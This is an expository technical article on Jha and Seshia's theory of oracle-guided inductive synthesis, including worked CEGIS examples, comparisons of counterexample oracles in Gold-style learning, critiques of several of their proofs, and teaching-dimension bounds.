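# Jha and Seshia's theory of formal inductive synthesis and its role in the VeHICaL project

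## How a learner and a checker build a program together

Formal synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, a formal statement of which programs or behaviours count as correct. In formal inductive synthesis, a learner generalises from examples, and a checking procedure supplies examples and tests the programs the learner proposes. Jha and Seshia (2015) presented the general theory of this method in *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*. Susmit Jha was then at United Technologies Research Center and Sanjit Seshia at the University of California, Berkeley. The journal version appeared in *Acta Informatica* in 2017. Seshia also led VeHICaL, a US National Science Foundation project on semi-autonomous vehicles that began in September 2016.

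Deductive synthesis is the older way to produce a correct program. It constructively proves that every input has an output meeting the specification, and the program is derived from that proof. Inductive synthesis searches for a program that fits a set of input-output examples. Lecture slides from the University of Washington compare the two methods. Deductive synthesis explores only correct programs, but it needs a complete specification and enough axioms about the domain. Inductive synthesis can work from a partial specification without axioms, though it is often less efficient and gives weaker guarantees.

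The weakness of induction is that more than one rule can fit the same data. *Formal Inductive Synthesis*, a lecture by Seshia (2016) at a winter school in India, gives the example of finding a rule of the form ax + by ≥ c that holds at the points (0, 42), (1, 43) and (2, 45). Both −x + y ≥ 42 and −x + y ≥ 0 fit. The data don't favour either, so the learner needs a built-in preference (an "inductive bias") or more information. In formal inductive synthesis, much of that information comes from the checker.

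### A loop run by hand

The same lecture illustrates the best-known form of the method, counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS), with the task of finding a function f(x, y) that returns the larger of two integers. The specification requires f(x, y) to be at least x, at least y, and equal to one of the two. The learner searches a set of programs called the candidate class, which contains the terms x, y, 0 and 1 and anything built from them with if-then-else and comparisons.

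| Round | Inputs collected | Candidate | Checker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | x | Wrong at (0, 1): gives 0, should give 1 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | y | Wrong at (1, 0): gives 0, should give 1 |
| 3 | (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1 | Wrong at (0, 0): gives 1, should give 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1), (1, 0), (0, 0) | if x ≤ y then y else x | Correct for all integers |

Each wrong answer in the last column is a counterexample, a concrete behaviour showing that the candidate breaks the specification. The constant 1, proposed in round 3, is far from a maximum function, but it gives the right output on both inputs collected so far, which is all the learner guarantees. After (0, 0) is added, no single-symbol term fits all the examples, so the learner has to try conditionals. The conditional "if x ≤ 0 then y else 1" also fits all three inputs, so a learner that happened to reach it first would need another round, with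 a counterexample such as (2, 0).

The loop can also end in failure. Suppose the candidate class contained only linear expressions ax + by + c. The input (0, 0) forces c = 0, (0, 1) forces b = 1 and (1, 0) forces a = 1, which leaves x + y. At (1, 1) that gives 2 instead of 1, so four inputs rule out the entire infinite class.

### The problem and its parts

Jha and Seshia state the problem in terms of sets. An example is one possible behaviour of a program, either an input with its output or, for a system that keeps running, a trace of inputs and outputs. They call the set of all examples **E**. A program c is the set of its behaviours, c ⊆ **E**, so two programs with different code but the same behaviour count as one. The candidate class 𝒞 (their term is "concept class") is a set of programs, and the specification Φ is the set of correct programs in 𝒞. For the maximum function, Φ has one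 member. If the task is to find a linear function that is never below x + 42, Φ contains x + 42, x + 50 and infinitely many others.

Researchers in formal methods more commonly define a specification as a set of permitted behaviours. Jha and Seshia chose the wider definition because some requirements, including certain security policies, cannot be checked by testing each behaviour separately. An example is positive if at least one correct program contains it, and negative otherwise.

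The learner can get information about **E** and Φ only by querying an oracle, which is usually a verifier, a solver or a simulator. An oracle interface 𝒪 lists the kinds of query the learner may make and the kind of response each receives. Together, ⟨𝒞, **E**, Φ, 𝒪⟩ define a formal inductive synthesis problem, in which the learner must find a member of 𝒞 that satisfies Φ, given only 𝒞 and 𝒪.

Oracle-guided inductive synthesis (OGIS) is Jha and Seshia's name for the family of procedures that attack this problem by dialogue. Write **D**\* for the set of finite dialogues, each a sequence of query-response pairs, **Q** for the queries and **R** for the responses. The two parts of the procedure are then maps:

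- learner: **D**\* → **Q** × 𝒞
- oracle: **D**\* × **Q** → **R**

The learner uses the history so far to produce its next query and its current candidate. The oracle uses that history and the query to produce a response. Both the learner and the oracle may be nondeterministic, which matches practice, since a solver returns whichever counterexample its search reaches first. A dialogue solves the problem if the candidate eventually becomes correct and never changes again. A learner and oracle count as solving the problem if at least one such dialogue exists, so some of their runs may fail. The total work in a procedure depends on the work in each call to the learner, the work in each call to the oracle, and the number of rounds.

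### Seven kinds of query

Jha and Seshia list seven common query types and leave the list open to additions.

| Query | What the learner sends | What the oracle returns |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | One example | Its label, positive or negative |
| Positive witness | A bare request | A positive example, if one exists |
| Negative witness | A bare request | A negative example, if one exists |
| Counterexample | A candidate | A counterexample, if the oracle can find one; otherwise an empty response |
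| Correctness | A candidate | "Yes", or "no" with a counterexample |
| Crafted correctness | A program and a specification, both of the learner's own making | The same as for correctness, judged by the new specification |
| Distinguishing input | Some examples and a candidate that fits them | A different program that also fits them, with an example on which the two differ; or "no" |

Counterexample queries and correctness queries look alike, but a response with no counterexample means something different for each. An oracle that answers correctness queries must return a counterexample whenever the candidate is wrong, so the absence of one proves the candidate correct. An oracle that answers counterexample queries returns only genuine counterexamples, but it may miss an existing error and return none. For example, a simulator that tries only pairs with x ≤ y would find no error in y, the second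 candidate in the hand-run loop, and the loop would stop with a wrong program.

Jha and Seshia include the weaker query because for many systems nothing stronger is available. Verification may be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case, but a search for errors can still find real ones. In an example from Seshia's lecture, the "program" to learn is a requirement that a car's engine controller meets. The learner first proposes a bound of 5 milliseconds on the settling time. A falsifier (a tool that searches for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist) finds runs that exceed it, so the learner raises the bound to 5.3 and eventually to 6.3, where the falsifier finds no more violations. The final bound is a well-tested conjecture, since a longer search could still find a run that exceeds it.

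A counterexample need not carry a label. It may be a behaviour that the candidate has and no correct program shares, or one that the candidate lacks and some correct program has, and the learner may need a membership query to find out which. When several programs are correct, a missing behaviour is weak evidence against the candidate, since x + 42 lacks every behaviour of x + 50 and both are correct. For partial specifications, Jha and Seshia therefore describe a special form of query, the subsumption query, whose counterexample is always a forbidden behaviour that the candidate exhibits. Where exactly one program is correct, an equivalence query can return any behaviour on which the candidate and the target disagree.

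### Three earlier methods in the same frame

Equivalence queries come from Dana Angluin's work on learning in the 1980s. Angluin's 1988 paper *Queries and Concept Learning* replaced the usual stream of ready-made examples with a fixed set of oracles that answer specific kinds of question about an unknown set. Angluin's algorithm L\* learns a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects strings, from membership and equivalence queries. Lecture notes from the University of Warsaw explain why it uses both. Infinitely many regular languages (the sets of strings that finite automata can recognise) agree with any finite set of membership answers, so membership queries alone can never identify the right language. Equivalence queries alone could, by trying every regular language in turn, but this would be impractically slow. With both, the number of queries L\* needs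 is polynomial in the size of the smallest correct automaton and the size of the counterexamples.

CEGIS itself dates from 2006, when Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, in *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs*, let programmers write a "sketch": a program with holes, alongside a slow but clear reference program. Seshia was one of the co-authors. To isolate the rightmost 0-bit of a word x, for instance, the programmer writes ~(x + ??) & (x + ??), and the synthesizer fills the holes with 0 and 1. In general, if P is the reference program and S(x, c) is the sketch with hole values c, the task is to establish

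∃c ∀x : P(x) = S(x, c).

The system splits this formula between two SAT solvers, programs that find values making a Boolean formula true or prove that none exist. One solver looks for a c that works on all inputs collected so far, starting from a single random input. The other fixes c and looks for an x on which the sketch and the reference disagree. If it finds one, the system adds that x to the collection. The loop must end because m input bits allow only 2^m inputs. In practice it ended far sooner. One round of the AES cipher has a 256-bit input, and its sketch left 32,768 bits of lookup tables open, yet the loop finished after 655 iterations and about an hour.

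Jha and Seshia model CEGIS in the OGIS framework with two queries, one for a positive witness and one for a counterexample. This interface is weaker than that of the 2006 system, whose second solver could prove a candidate correct. They chose the weaker interface to cover later versions whose checkers cannot prove correctness. When a checker can, the correctness query replaces the counterexample query.

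Sometimes there is no specification that a checker could usefully work with. Jha, Gulwani and colleagues (2010), in *Oracle-Guided Component-Based Program Synthesis*, faced this with malicious code whose author had deliberately scrambled it. Analysts can run such a program but can hardly reason about its text. The method assembles loop-free programs from a library of components, using an SMT solver, which extends SAT solving to arithmetic and similar theories. Seshia (2012), in *Sciduction*, describes the steps:

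1. Run the scrambled program on one or more random inputs and record the outputs.
2. Have the solver build a program that agrees with every recorded pair.
3. Have it look for a second program that also agrees but behaves differently somewhere, together with an input on which the two differ.
4. Run the scrambled program on that input, record the output and return to step 2. If no second program exists, stop.

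In the maximum task, both y and the constant 1 fit after the input (0, 1). They differ at (1, 0), where the true output of 1 eliminates y. The constant and the correct conditional differ at (0, 0), and the process continues until only one behaviour remains. None of these steps uses a specification. In one published case, the method took under half a second to reduce nested branches inside a loop to four lines that multiply a number by 45. Jha and Seshia's version of the interface adds a correctness query, which the learner uses sparingly, once a single program is left.

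### Where this departs from machine learning

Machine learning also learns from examples, but Jha and Seshia name four ways it differs from formal synthesis. Traditional machine learning uses specialised candidate classes, such as half-spaces or decision trees, and algorithms tailored to each, while formal synthesis searches general programs or automata with general-purpose solvers. These two differences reflect usual practice, and Seshia's lecture cautions that the comparison is between a typical synthesizer and a typical learning algorithm. The standard of success is a deeper difference. Machine learning tolerates noisy data and some misclassification and minimises a cost, whereas a synthesizer has to meet a formal specification exactly.

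In formal synthesis, the engineer chooses or builds the oracle, so its design is part of the solution. Most machine learning draws its examples from a corpus and has no oracle. Angluin's line of research has one but treats it as a black box that comes with the problem and need only return some valid answer. This difference shapes the whole theory of formal synthesis. It raises the question of which counterexample the oracle should return when several are valid, a question that had little place in the older theory.

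### Induction, deduction and structure

The framework builds on an idea that Seshia had been developing for some years, that learning and verification each supply what the other lacks. In the loops above, a solver produces the examples that a learner needs. Learning can also help verification. Seshia's lecture gives the example of a system that starts at x = 1, y = 1 and at each step replaces both numbers with their sum. The claim is that y never drops below 1. The obvious proof by induction on the number of steps fails, because y ≥ 1 alone does not exclude a state such as x = −5, y = 1, from which y becomes −4. Adding the condition x ≥ 1 repairs the proof. Finding that condition is a synthesis problem. A learner can guess the condition from sample runs and leave the proof to a solver.

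In 2012 Seshia named the combination "sciduction", for structure-constrained induction and deduction. A structure hypothesis restricts the form of the thing to synthesize, as a sketch or a component library does. An inductive engine learns from examples within that restriction. A deductive engine answers queries during this process by generating examples, labelling them or constructing candidates. It must be "lightweight", meaning that the problems it solves are easier than the original one. Sketching meets this condition because each solver call is an ordinary SAT problem, while the full task has a "there exists" followed by a "for all" and belongs to a class that theorists believe is harder. Seshia's 2015 article *Combining Induction, Deduction, and Structure for Verification and Synthesis* presented reducing verification to synthesis, and solving the resulting problems with sciduction,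 as two trends that could help with the hardest obstacles in formal methods.

The soundness guarantee also depends on the structure hypothesis. Seshia calls the hypothesis valid if the restricted class contains a correct artifact whenever one exists, and he requires a sciductive procedure to be sound only when its hypothesis is valid. The effect of an invalid hypothesis depends on the oracle. In CEGIS with a checker that can prove correctness, the loop finds no program, but it never returns a wrong one. The distinguishing-input method has no such protection without a final check. If the component library cannot express the right program, the method may report failure, or it may return a program that matches every recorded example but is still wrong.

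## Which counterexamples lead to the right program

The loop always ends if the candidate class is finite and every round rules out at least one candidate. If the class is infinite, the loop may run forever, and whether it does could depend on which counterexamples the oracle returns. Jha and Seshia (2014) raised this question in *Are There Good Mistakes?*, a workshop paper they later expanded into the general theory.

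Jha and Seshia give the example of a program that accepts a point with integer coordinates if it lies in the square with corners (−1, −1) and (1, 1). The candidates are all rectangles, and the learner starts by accepting the whole plane. If the oracle always returns the wrongly accepted point closest to the origin, the answers (0, 2), (0, −2), (2, 0) and (−2, 0) fix the four sides. An answer of (0, 2) also shows that (0, 1) belongs inside, since otherwise the oracle would have returned (0, 1) first. An oracle that may return any wrongly accepted point could start with (0, 1000), which narrows the search far less. The question is whether the learner can still find the right program by asking for more counterexamples.

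### Settling on an answer

Jha and Seshia count synthesis as successful when the candidate program becomes correct and never changes again. E. Mark Gold introduced this standard in 1964, and it was a popular model of learning until the 1980s, according to Shafer's *Language Identification in the Limit* (2021). If all possible behaviours are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, a program is a set of natural numbers. The learner knows a class of such sets, one of which is the target. It receives the target's members one at a time, in any order, and makes a guess after each. It identifies the target in the limit if its guess becomes correct after finitely many examples and never changes again, even if the learner doesn't know this has happened. To learn a class, it must succeed on every target in the class, whatever the order of the examples.

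The class of initial segments contains the set {0, …, i} for every i. A learner that always guesses "everything up to the largest number seen" succeeds on this class, although the numbers seen so far never rule out a larger one.

Adding the single set ℕ of all natural numbers makes this class impossible to learn from positive examples. Gold proves this by constructing a stream of examples for any supposed learner. The stream gives 0 and then pauses until the learner guesses {0}, which it must do eventually, since {0} might be the target. It then gives 1 and pauses until the learner guesses {0, 1}, then gives 2, and so on. The full stream contains every natural number, so ℕ is a possible target, but the learner has changed its guess infinitely often. *Negative Data in Learning Languages*, a survey by Jain and Kinber (2007), gives the similar result that no learner can identify the class of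 all finite sets plus any one infinite set from positive examples alone.

The trap depends on allowing blanks in the example stream before every member of the target has appeared. If a blank could only mean that a finite target had run out of members, the first blank would reveal that the examples so far made up the whole target. Gold's model allows both blanks and repeats. Jha and Seshia rule out repeats, but their definition of the example stream leaves room for blanks.

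### Four oracles and two learners

The classes in Jha and Seshia's theory are indexed, which means that one algorithm can decide, given i and n, whether n belongs to the i-th set. In each round of CEGIS, the learner gets a positive example and the oracle's verdict on its candidate. Write C for the candidate and L for the target. Every counterexample here is a number in C but not in L, so only the positive examples can expose a candidate that includes too little. The theory compares four oracles:

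- An arbitrary oracle may return any number in C but not in L.
- A minimal oracle returns the smallest such number.
- A constant-bounded oracle returns one below a fixed bound B.
- A positive-bounded oracle returns one below the largest positive example seen so far.

Each oracle must return a counterexample of its kind if one exists. The minimal oracle reflects work on debugging, where small counterexamples help locate an error. The constant bound models verifiers that explore runs only up to a fixed length. The positive bound models engineers who simulate a system for about as long as its longest known good run.

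A learner with unlimited memory can store everything it has seen. A learner with finite memory computes its next guess from its current guess, the latest example, the latest counterexample and a store that must eventually stop growing. For finite memory, Jha and Seshia claim the following:

| Oracles compared | Claimed relation | Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal and arbitrary | Equal power | 5.1 |
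| Constant-bounded and arbitrary | Constant-bounded is strictly weaker | 5.2 |
| Positive-bounded and arbitrary | Each can learn a class that the other cannot | 5.3, from Lemmas 5.4 and 5.5 |
| Constant-bounded and positive-bounded | Each can learn a class that the other cannot | 5.6 |

For learners with unlimited memory, Jha and Seshia again find that minimal counterexamples are as powerful as arbitrary ones, but that positive-bounded counterexamples are strictly weaker. Surprisingly, Lemma 5.5 shows that restricting the oracle can help a learner with limited memory.

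### Minimal counterexamples add no power

The published proof of Theorem 5.1 uses a simulation in which the learner finds the smallest counterexample from an arbitrary one, c. The smallest is at most c, so the learner asks the oracle about {0}, {1}, {2} and so on up to {c}, and takes the first number that the oracle rejects.

Suppose the target is the multiples of 3 and the candidate is the even numbers. The candidate wrongly includes 2, 4, 8, 10 and so on. Suppose the oracle returns 10 as a counterexample. The learner asks about {0}, which the oracle accepts, and then about {1}, which the oracle rejects because 1 is not a multiple of 3. The published formula therefore gives 1 as the smallest counterexample, but 1 is odd, so the candidate does not contain it. The learner should ask only about members of the candidate. It would then skip 1, ask about {2} and correctly identify 2 as the smallest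 counterexample.

The theorem holds when the probes are limited in this way. Jain and Kinber had already proved it for finite-memory learners in *Iterative Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (2006). They also handled a complication that the later proof does not address. Their learner makes one query per example, so new examples arrive while it is still probing. It stores these as a backlog and works through them afterwards. The backlog disappears once the learner has found the smallest counterexample to every wrong candidate it will try, so the store stays finite.

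Smallest and arbitrary counterexamples give a learner equal power, but smallest ones can let it reach the target with fewer changes of guess. Suppose the class consists of ℕ and its initial segments, and the learner first guesses ℕ. If the smallest counterexample is 8, the target must be {0, …, 7}, so the learner needs to change its guess only once. Jain and Kinber note that with arbitrary counterexamples, no fixed number of changes is enough for the whole class.

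The simulation depends on queries about sets such as {2}, which usually lie outside the candidate class. Jha and Seshia's formal definition allows only queries about members of the class, but their proofs also use queries about sets outside it. Allowing such queries is reasonable because a general-purpose verifier can check programs that the learner would never propose as a final answer. However, any comparison of learners must use the same rule for all of them.

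### The proofs that one oracle is stronger

Showing that one oracle is stronger than another requires a class that some learner can identify using the first oracle but no learner can identify using the second. The 2015 preprint and the 2017 journal version use the same classes and essentially the same proofs, but differ in two details.

One change in the journal version moves an index in the definition of the positive-bounded oracle back by one example. Such shifts can matter. Jain and Kinber found classes of infinite sets on which a finite-memory learner does better with an arbitrary oracle than with a positive-bounded one. The advantage on infinite sets disappears if the bound also includes the next example.

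The other change fixes the argument that a learner with unlimited memory and an arbitrary oracle can imitate one with a constant-bounded oracle. In the preprint, when a counterexample x exceeds the bound, the learner removes x from its candidate and asks again. If the candidate is ℕ, the target is {0, …, 9} and the bound is 5, the oracle can answer 10, 11, 12 and so on forever. In the journal version, the learner removes x and everything above it, so each new counterexample is smaller than the last and the process ends.

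For finite memory, Jha and Seshia have the learner ignore counterexamples above the bound, which does not work either. If the candidate is the even numbers, the target is the multiples of 3 and the bound is 5, an arbitrary oracle may return 10. A learner that ignores 10 has no counterexample, whereas a constant-bounded oracle would have to return 2 or 4. The learner can avoid both problems by asking only about the part of the candidate below the bound.

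The choice of classes is a more serious weakness. To separate arbitrary from constant-bounded counterexamples, the proof of Theorem 5.2 uses the sets {n : n > i}, with i above some constant. A constant-bounded oracle cannot tell the sets with large i apart. But it doesn't have to, because the smallest positive example reveals i. The learner that Jha and Seshia give for the arbitrary oracle looks at nothing else, so it works just as well with any oracle. (Their 2014 paper states Gold's result too broadly, as if a single infinite set in a class always ruled out learning from positive examples. Every set in this class is infinite, and the class is easy.)

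Lemma 5.4 has the same flaw. It uses the initial segments {0, …, i} to show that arbitrary counterexamples can do what positive-bounded ones cannot. A positive-bounded oracle never finds a counterexample for these sets, because every number below a member is also a member. But the learner can still eventually reach the right set by guessing every number up to the largest one seen.

Adding ℕ to the initial segments repairs both proofs. Jain and Kinber use this class to separate arbitrary from positive-bounded counterexamples. With an arbitrary oracle, the learner first guesses ℕ. If the oracle finds no counterexample, ℕ is correct. If it finds one, the target is an initial segment, and the learner need only keep track of the largest number seen. A positive-bounded oracle still never returns a counterexample, so the learner has only positive examples and, by Gold's argument, cannot learn the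 class even with unlimited memory. The same argument works for a constant-bounded oracle if the examples start with all the numbers below B, since every remaining possible target contains them.

Theorem 5.6 again relies on the sets {n : n > i} and on the initial segments with i < B. Positive examples suffice for both classes, so neither half of the theorem has a valid proof.

A learner can identify some classes with a positive-bounded oracle that it cannot identify with a constant-bounded one. Jha and Seshia use one such class in the 2014 paper to illustrate Gold's result. It contains ℕ and every set formed by removing one number from ℕ. The learner guesses ℕ until a counterexample x appears, and then guesses ℕ without x. A positive-bounded oracle can return x once a larger positive example has arrived. A constant-bounded oracle with bound B never returns x if x ≥ B. The learner then cannot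 identify the set, because no finite run of positive examples can distinguish ℕ from ℕ with one large number missing.

The other half, that constant-bounded counterexamples sometimes do better than positive-bounded ones, is false if learners may query sets outside the class. A constant-bounded oracle only gives information about numbers below B, and a learner with a positive-bounded oracle can get all this information too. It stores its examples until it sees one that is at least B, then queries {0}, {1}, …, {B − 1} and records the answers. From these it can work out what a constant-bounded oracle would return for any candidate. If every example is below B, the target has at most B members, and the learner can store them all.

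### Whether a restricted oracle can help

The class in Lemma 5.5 contains both infinite and finite sets. The infinite sets consist of powers of 2, and for the proof to work, there must be exactly one of them for each smallest member. The finite sets contain numbers of the form 2^i or 3·2^i, including at least one multiple of 3.

While only powers of 2 arrive, the learner can store just the smallest and guess the corresponding infinite set. If 12 = 3·2² arrives, the target is finite, and the learner needs the earlier powers of 2 that it did not store. It can use a positive-bounded oracle to find an upper bound on them. The learner queries {9}, {27}, {81} and so on, whose elements are in none of the targets. The oracle returns each number exactly when some earlier example exceeds it. A learner that has seen 2, 16, 32 and 12 gets back 9 and 27 but not 81, so none of its examples exceeds 81.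 It then queries {1}, {2}, {4} and so on up to {64}, and the powers of 2 that the oracle does not return are members of the target.

The published procedure counts 64 as a member whether or not it is one, because no example exceeds 64 and the oracle therefore cannot return it. An extra query about {63} would prevent this mistake. If the oracle returned nothing, the learner could tell that no example as large as 64 had arrived.

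Jha and Seshia argue that recovery is impossible with the arbitrary oracle. Once a learner has settled on an infinite set, seeing one more member of that set, 2^m, does not change its state. When 3·2^p arrives later, the learner is in the same state whether or not it saw 2^m, so it must give the same answer for two different targets.

But the learner can test whether 2^m is in the target by proposing the set {2^m, 3·2^p}, which is in the class. Once 3·2^p is known to be in the target, the oracle rejects this set exactly when 2^m is not in the target. However, an arbitrary oracle gives the learner no point at which to stop, since there are infinitely many m to try.

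The learner can avoid that problem by not forgetting too soon. An infinite guess cannot fit inside a finite target, so if the target is finite, an arbitrary oracle has to reject every infinite guess. The proof carries the oracle's answers over from the infinite target to the finite ones and misses this. A learner can use the rejections as follows:

1. Store every example, and guess the infinite set that goes with the smallest power of 2 so far.
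2. If the oracle finds no counterexample to that guess, the target is infinite. Discard everything except the smallest number, and go on guessing from that alone.
3. If a multiple of 3 arrives, guess exactly the stored set, and add any later examples to it.

With a finite target, the learner discards nothing, and its store stops growing once it has seen every member. With an infinite target, the oracle accepts a guess once the smallest member has arrived, if not earlier. All the guesses belong to the class, so the method works under either rule about queries. Arbitrary counterexamples are therefore enough to learn this class, so the class cannot support the lemma.

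Jain and Kinber had reported the same surprising result in 2006, for a different class and with a sound proof. Their class includes sets whose members a program can list, even if no program can decide membership. The smallest member of each such set encodes the program that lists the set. Some of these sets are finite, so the absence of a counterexample does not show that the target is infinite, and the learner can't tell when it is safe to forget. Their proof also takes the oracle's answers into account. A learner that settles has received only finitely many different counterexamples, so there is always a forgotten number it learned nothing about. Both learners in their comparison may query any listable set.

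No indexed class can show the same effect under that rule, because Jain and Kinber prove that a finite-memory learner with arbitrary counterexamples can learn every indexed class L₀, L₁, L₂, …. The learner works through the list and always guesses the union of the current set L_j, any earlier sets the oracle has accepted, and a few stored examples.

- If the oracle rejects the union, L_j must be at fault, because everything else in the union lies inside the target. The learner drops L_j, stores the latest example and moves to the next set.
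- If the oracle accepts the union but the latest example is not in L_j, the learner keeps L_j in the union, stores the example and moves on.
- If the oracle accepts and L_j contains the example, the learner stays where it is. It can forget the example, since L_j covers it.

The learner never moves past the target's place in the list, so it moves only a finite number of times. Its final union contains every example and nothing outside the target.

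Jha and Seshia's theory covers only indexed classes. If learners may query sets outside the class, as the proofs of Theorem 5.1 and Lemma 5.5 require, then Lemma 5.5 is false and the four oracles can be ranked by strength. Constant-bounded counterexamples are the weakest, positive-bounded ones are stronger, and minimal and arbitrary ones are tied as the strongest. The ranking is the same for finite and unlimited memory.

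If every query has to be a member of the class, the simulation behind Theorem 5.1 no longer works in general. Jain and Kinber also show that some indexed classes then cannot be learned by any finite-memory learner from arbitrary counterexamples. A positive-bounded oracle might help with one of these classes, but Lemma 5.5 does not give an example. Any such class would have to include finite sets, because arbitrary counterexamples are enough for indexed classes of infinite sets, even under this stricter rule.

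## How many examples the loop needs

With finitely many candidates, the loop eventually ends. Jha and Seshia measure how soon by the number of queries, which they call the loop's sample complexity. They count this separately from the work that the learner and the oracle do in each round.

An engineer can often reduce the number of counterexamples a learner needs by having it do more work per round. Given 1,024 candidates, a learner that tries them in order does little work per round but may need 1,023 counterexamples. Another learner could propose the majority vote, a program that accepts an example when more than half of the remaining candidates do. Each counterexample then eliminates at least half of the remaining candidates, so ten counterexamples are enough. But computing the vote can be much harder than finding one candidate that fits, and the resulting program may not be one of the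 candidates.

### Choosing the fewest examples is hard

In Theorem 6.1, Jha and Seshia argue that it is NP-hard to find the shortest list of labelled examples that rules out every candidate except a known target. No known algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. They start from set cover, a known NP-hard problem in which one must choose as few of the given sets as possible that together contain every element.

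Take the elements a, b, c and d, and the sets S₁ = {a, b}, S₂ = {b, c} and S₃ = {c, d}. The reduction creates a wrong program for each element and an example for each set. A wrong program disagrees with the target on an example exactly when the set contains the element. If the target rejects everything, the programs behave as follows:

| Program | e₁ | e₂ | e₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | reject | reject | reject |
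| A | accept | reject | reject |
| B | accept | accept | reject |
| C | reject | accept | accept |
| D | reject | reject | accept |

Example e₁ rules out A and B, and e₃ rules out C and D. No single example rules out all four, so the shortest list is e₁ and e₃, which corresponds to the smallest cover, S₁ and S₃. Any method that always found the shortest list would also solve set cover.

Goldman and Kearns had already proved in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1992) that the two problems are equivalent. They also noted that a greedy method, which keeps choosing the example that rules out the most remaining candidates, produces a list of examples within a logarithmic factor of the shortest. But these results apply when the candidates are listed one by one. A sketch with 20 unknown bits describes about a million candidates in a few lines, and Goldman and Kearns left open how hard the problem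 is for classes with such short descriptions.

Jha and Seshia state their theorem in terms of the number of queries in the loop, which can differ from the number of examples. In the table above, a learner that happens to propose the target first gets a "yes" and finishes after one query, without seeing any examples. Their proof shows that choosing the shortest list is hard.

### Teaching dimension

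Goldman and Kearns measure the length of these lists with the teaching dimension. For a target c, let T(c) contain every sequence of labelled examples that fits c and no other candidate. Then

TD(𝒞) = max over c in 𝒞 of (min over τ in T(c) of |τ|).

In words, find the shortest sufficient list for each target, then take the length of the longest of these lists.

Suppose a learner must identify one of 1,024 programs, each of which accepts a whole number x when x ≥ t, for a different threshold t from 1 to 1,024. If t is 700, a teacher need only show that the program rejects 699 and accepts 700. Two examples are enough for any threshold, so the teaching dimension is 2. A learner choosing its own examples needs about ten yes/no questions, because each answer can at best halve the remaining thresholds.

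Goldman and Kearns prove that the teaching dimension of boxes in d dimensions is 2 + 2d. The teacher gives two opposite corners as positive examples and, for each of the 2d faces, a negative example just outside it. A rectangle in the plane therefore takes six examples.

Jha and Seshia listed the teaching dimension of realistic program classes as an open problem. In 2016, they and Zhu studied octagons. In the plane, an octagon is the set of points that satisfy given limits on x, y, x + y and x − y, so it has at most eight sides. In *Incrementally Closing Octagons*, Chawdhary, Robbins and King (2016) describe octagons as a widely used way to represent relations between numbers in program analysis.

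The argument for boxes extends to octagons. An octagon with integer corners and eight long sides needs a positive example on each side, since otherwise a slightly smaller octagon would also fit. Each corner lies on two sides, so four positive examples at alternate corners cover all eight sides. Each side also needs its own negative example just outside it, which brings the total to twelve. With n variables there can be 2n² sides, so the number of negative examples can grow with the square of n.

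### Class size and VC dimension

Theorem 6.3, which Jha and Seshia take from Goldman and Kearns, relates the teaching dimension to two other measures of a class:

VC(𝒞) / log₂|𝒞| ≤ TD(𝒞) ≤ |𝒞| − 1.

Here |𝒞| is the number of candidates and VC(𝒞) is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that the class shatters. A class shatters a set if, for every way of labelling its examples, some candidate produces those labels. The VC dimension determines roughly how many random examples a learner needs to be approximately right. For thresholds it is 1, because no threshold accepts 3 and rejects 5.

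The lower bound is nearly trivial because it never exceeds 1. Shattering d examples requires 2^d different candidates, so VC(𝒞) is at most log₂|𝒞|. The upper bound holds because one example is always enough to rule out each wrong candidate.

Some classes reach the upper bound, such as the class made up of the empty set and the 100 one-element sets {1}, {2}, …, {100}. To teach the empty set, a teacher must show that each of the 100 numbers is outside it, because learning that 37 is outside rules out only {37}. The teaching dimension is therefore 100, although the VC dimension is 1, the same as for thresholds. Without the empty set, the teaching dimension drops to 1, since a single positive example identifies each remaining set. Goldman and Kearns prove that every class at the upper bound has one candidate whose removal lowers the teaching dimension to 1.

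The VC dimension can also be larger than the teaching dimension. In one such class, each of 1,024 programs accepts a different subset of the same ten examples, plus one example that no other program accepts. The class shatters the ten shared examples, so its VC dimension is ten, but its teaching dimension is one because the example that only one program accepts is enough to identify that program.

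### Whether the loop can beat the teaching dimension

According to Jha and Seshia's Theorem 6.2, the loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension. The class of 101 sets contradicts this. The learner can first guess the empty set. If the guess is right, the oracle answers "yes". If the target is {37}, the guess and the target differ only on 37, so the oracle must return 37, and the learner then knows the target. The loop therefore needs at most one counterexample, although the teaching dimension is 100.

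The proof assumes that the examples from a successful run rule out every other candidate. But when the target is the empty set, the run contains no examples, and the "yes" gives the learner as much information as 100 negative examples would.

The oracle's choice of counterexample can also carry information. Suppose the learner first proposes the threshold 1,024 and knows that the oracle always returns the smallest number that the candidate and target thresholds classify differently. If the target is 700, the oracle returns 700, and that one example reveals the threshold even though the teaching dimension is 2. Goldman and Kearns exclude such shortcuts by requiring a teaching sequence to work for every learner that fits the examples, because otherwise a teacher and a learner could agree on a code.

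The theorem does hold if labelled examples are the learner's only source of information. Goldman and Kearns prove this for membership queries. It also holds for the counterexample loop if the number of examples must suffice for every learner whose candidates fit the examples so far. As long as a wrong candidate fits, some such learner will propose it and need another counterexample. With the 101 sets, a learner could try all 100 one-element sets before the empty one.

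Under this second reading, the number of counterexamples the best oracle needs is exactly the teaching dimension. The oracle can draw them all from the shortest teaching sequence, because any wrong candidate that fits the examples so far must disagree with one of the remaining examples. The teaching dimension is therefore the number of counterexamples a good oracle can guarantee will be enough without knowing how the learner chooses candidates. A learner and an oracle designed together, as Jha and Seshia's framework allows, can need fewer.

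### Counterexamples without labels

A similar problem arises in verification when searching for an inductive invariant, a condition that holds at the start, excludes every bad state and remains true after every step. In *Complexity and Information in Invariant Inference*, Feldman, Immerman and colleagues (2019) studied a learner that chooses two conditions, α and β, and asks whether every step from a state satisfying α leads to a state satisfying β. They proved that finding a short invariant can require exponentially many such queries, even with unlimited computing power. The number of short candidates is only exponential, so a polynomial number of queries would be enough if each could rule out half the remaining candidates. The theorem therefore implies that no general strategy can always choose queries that do this.

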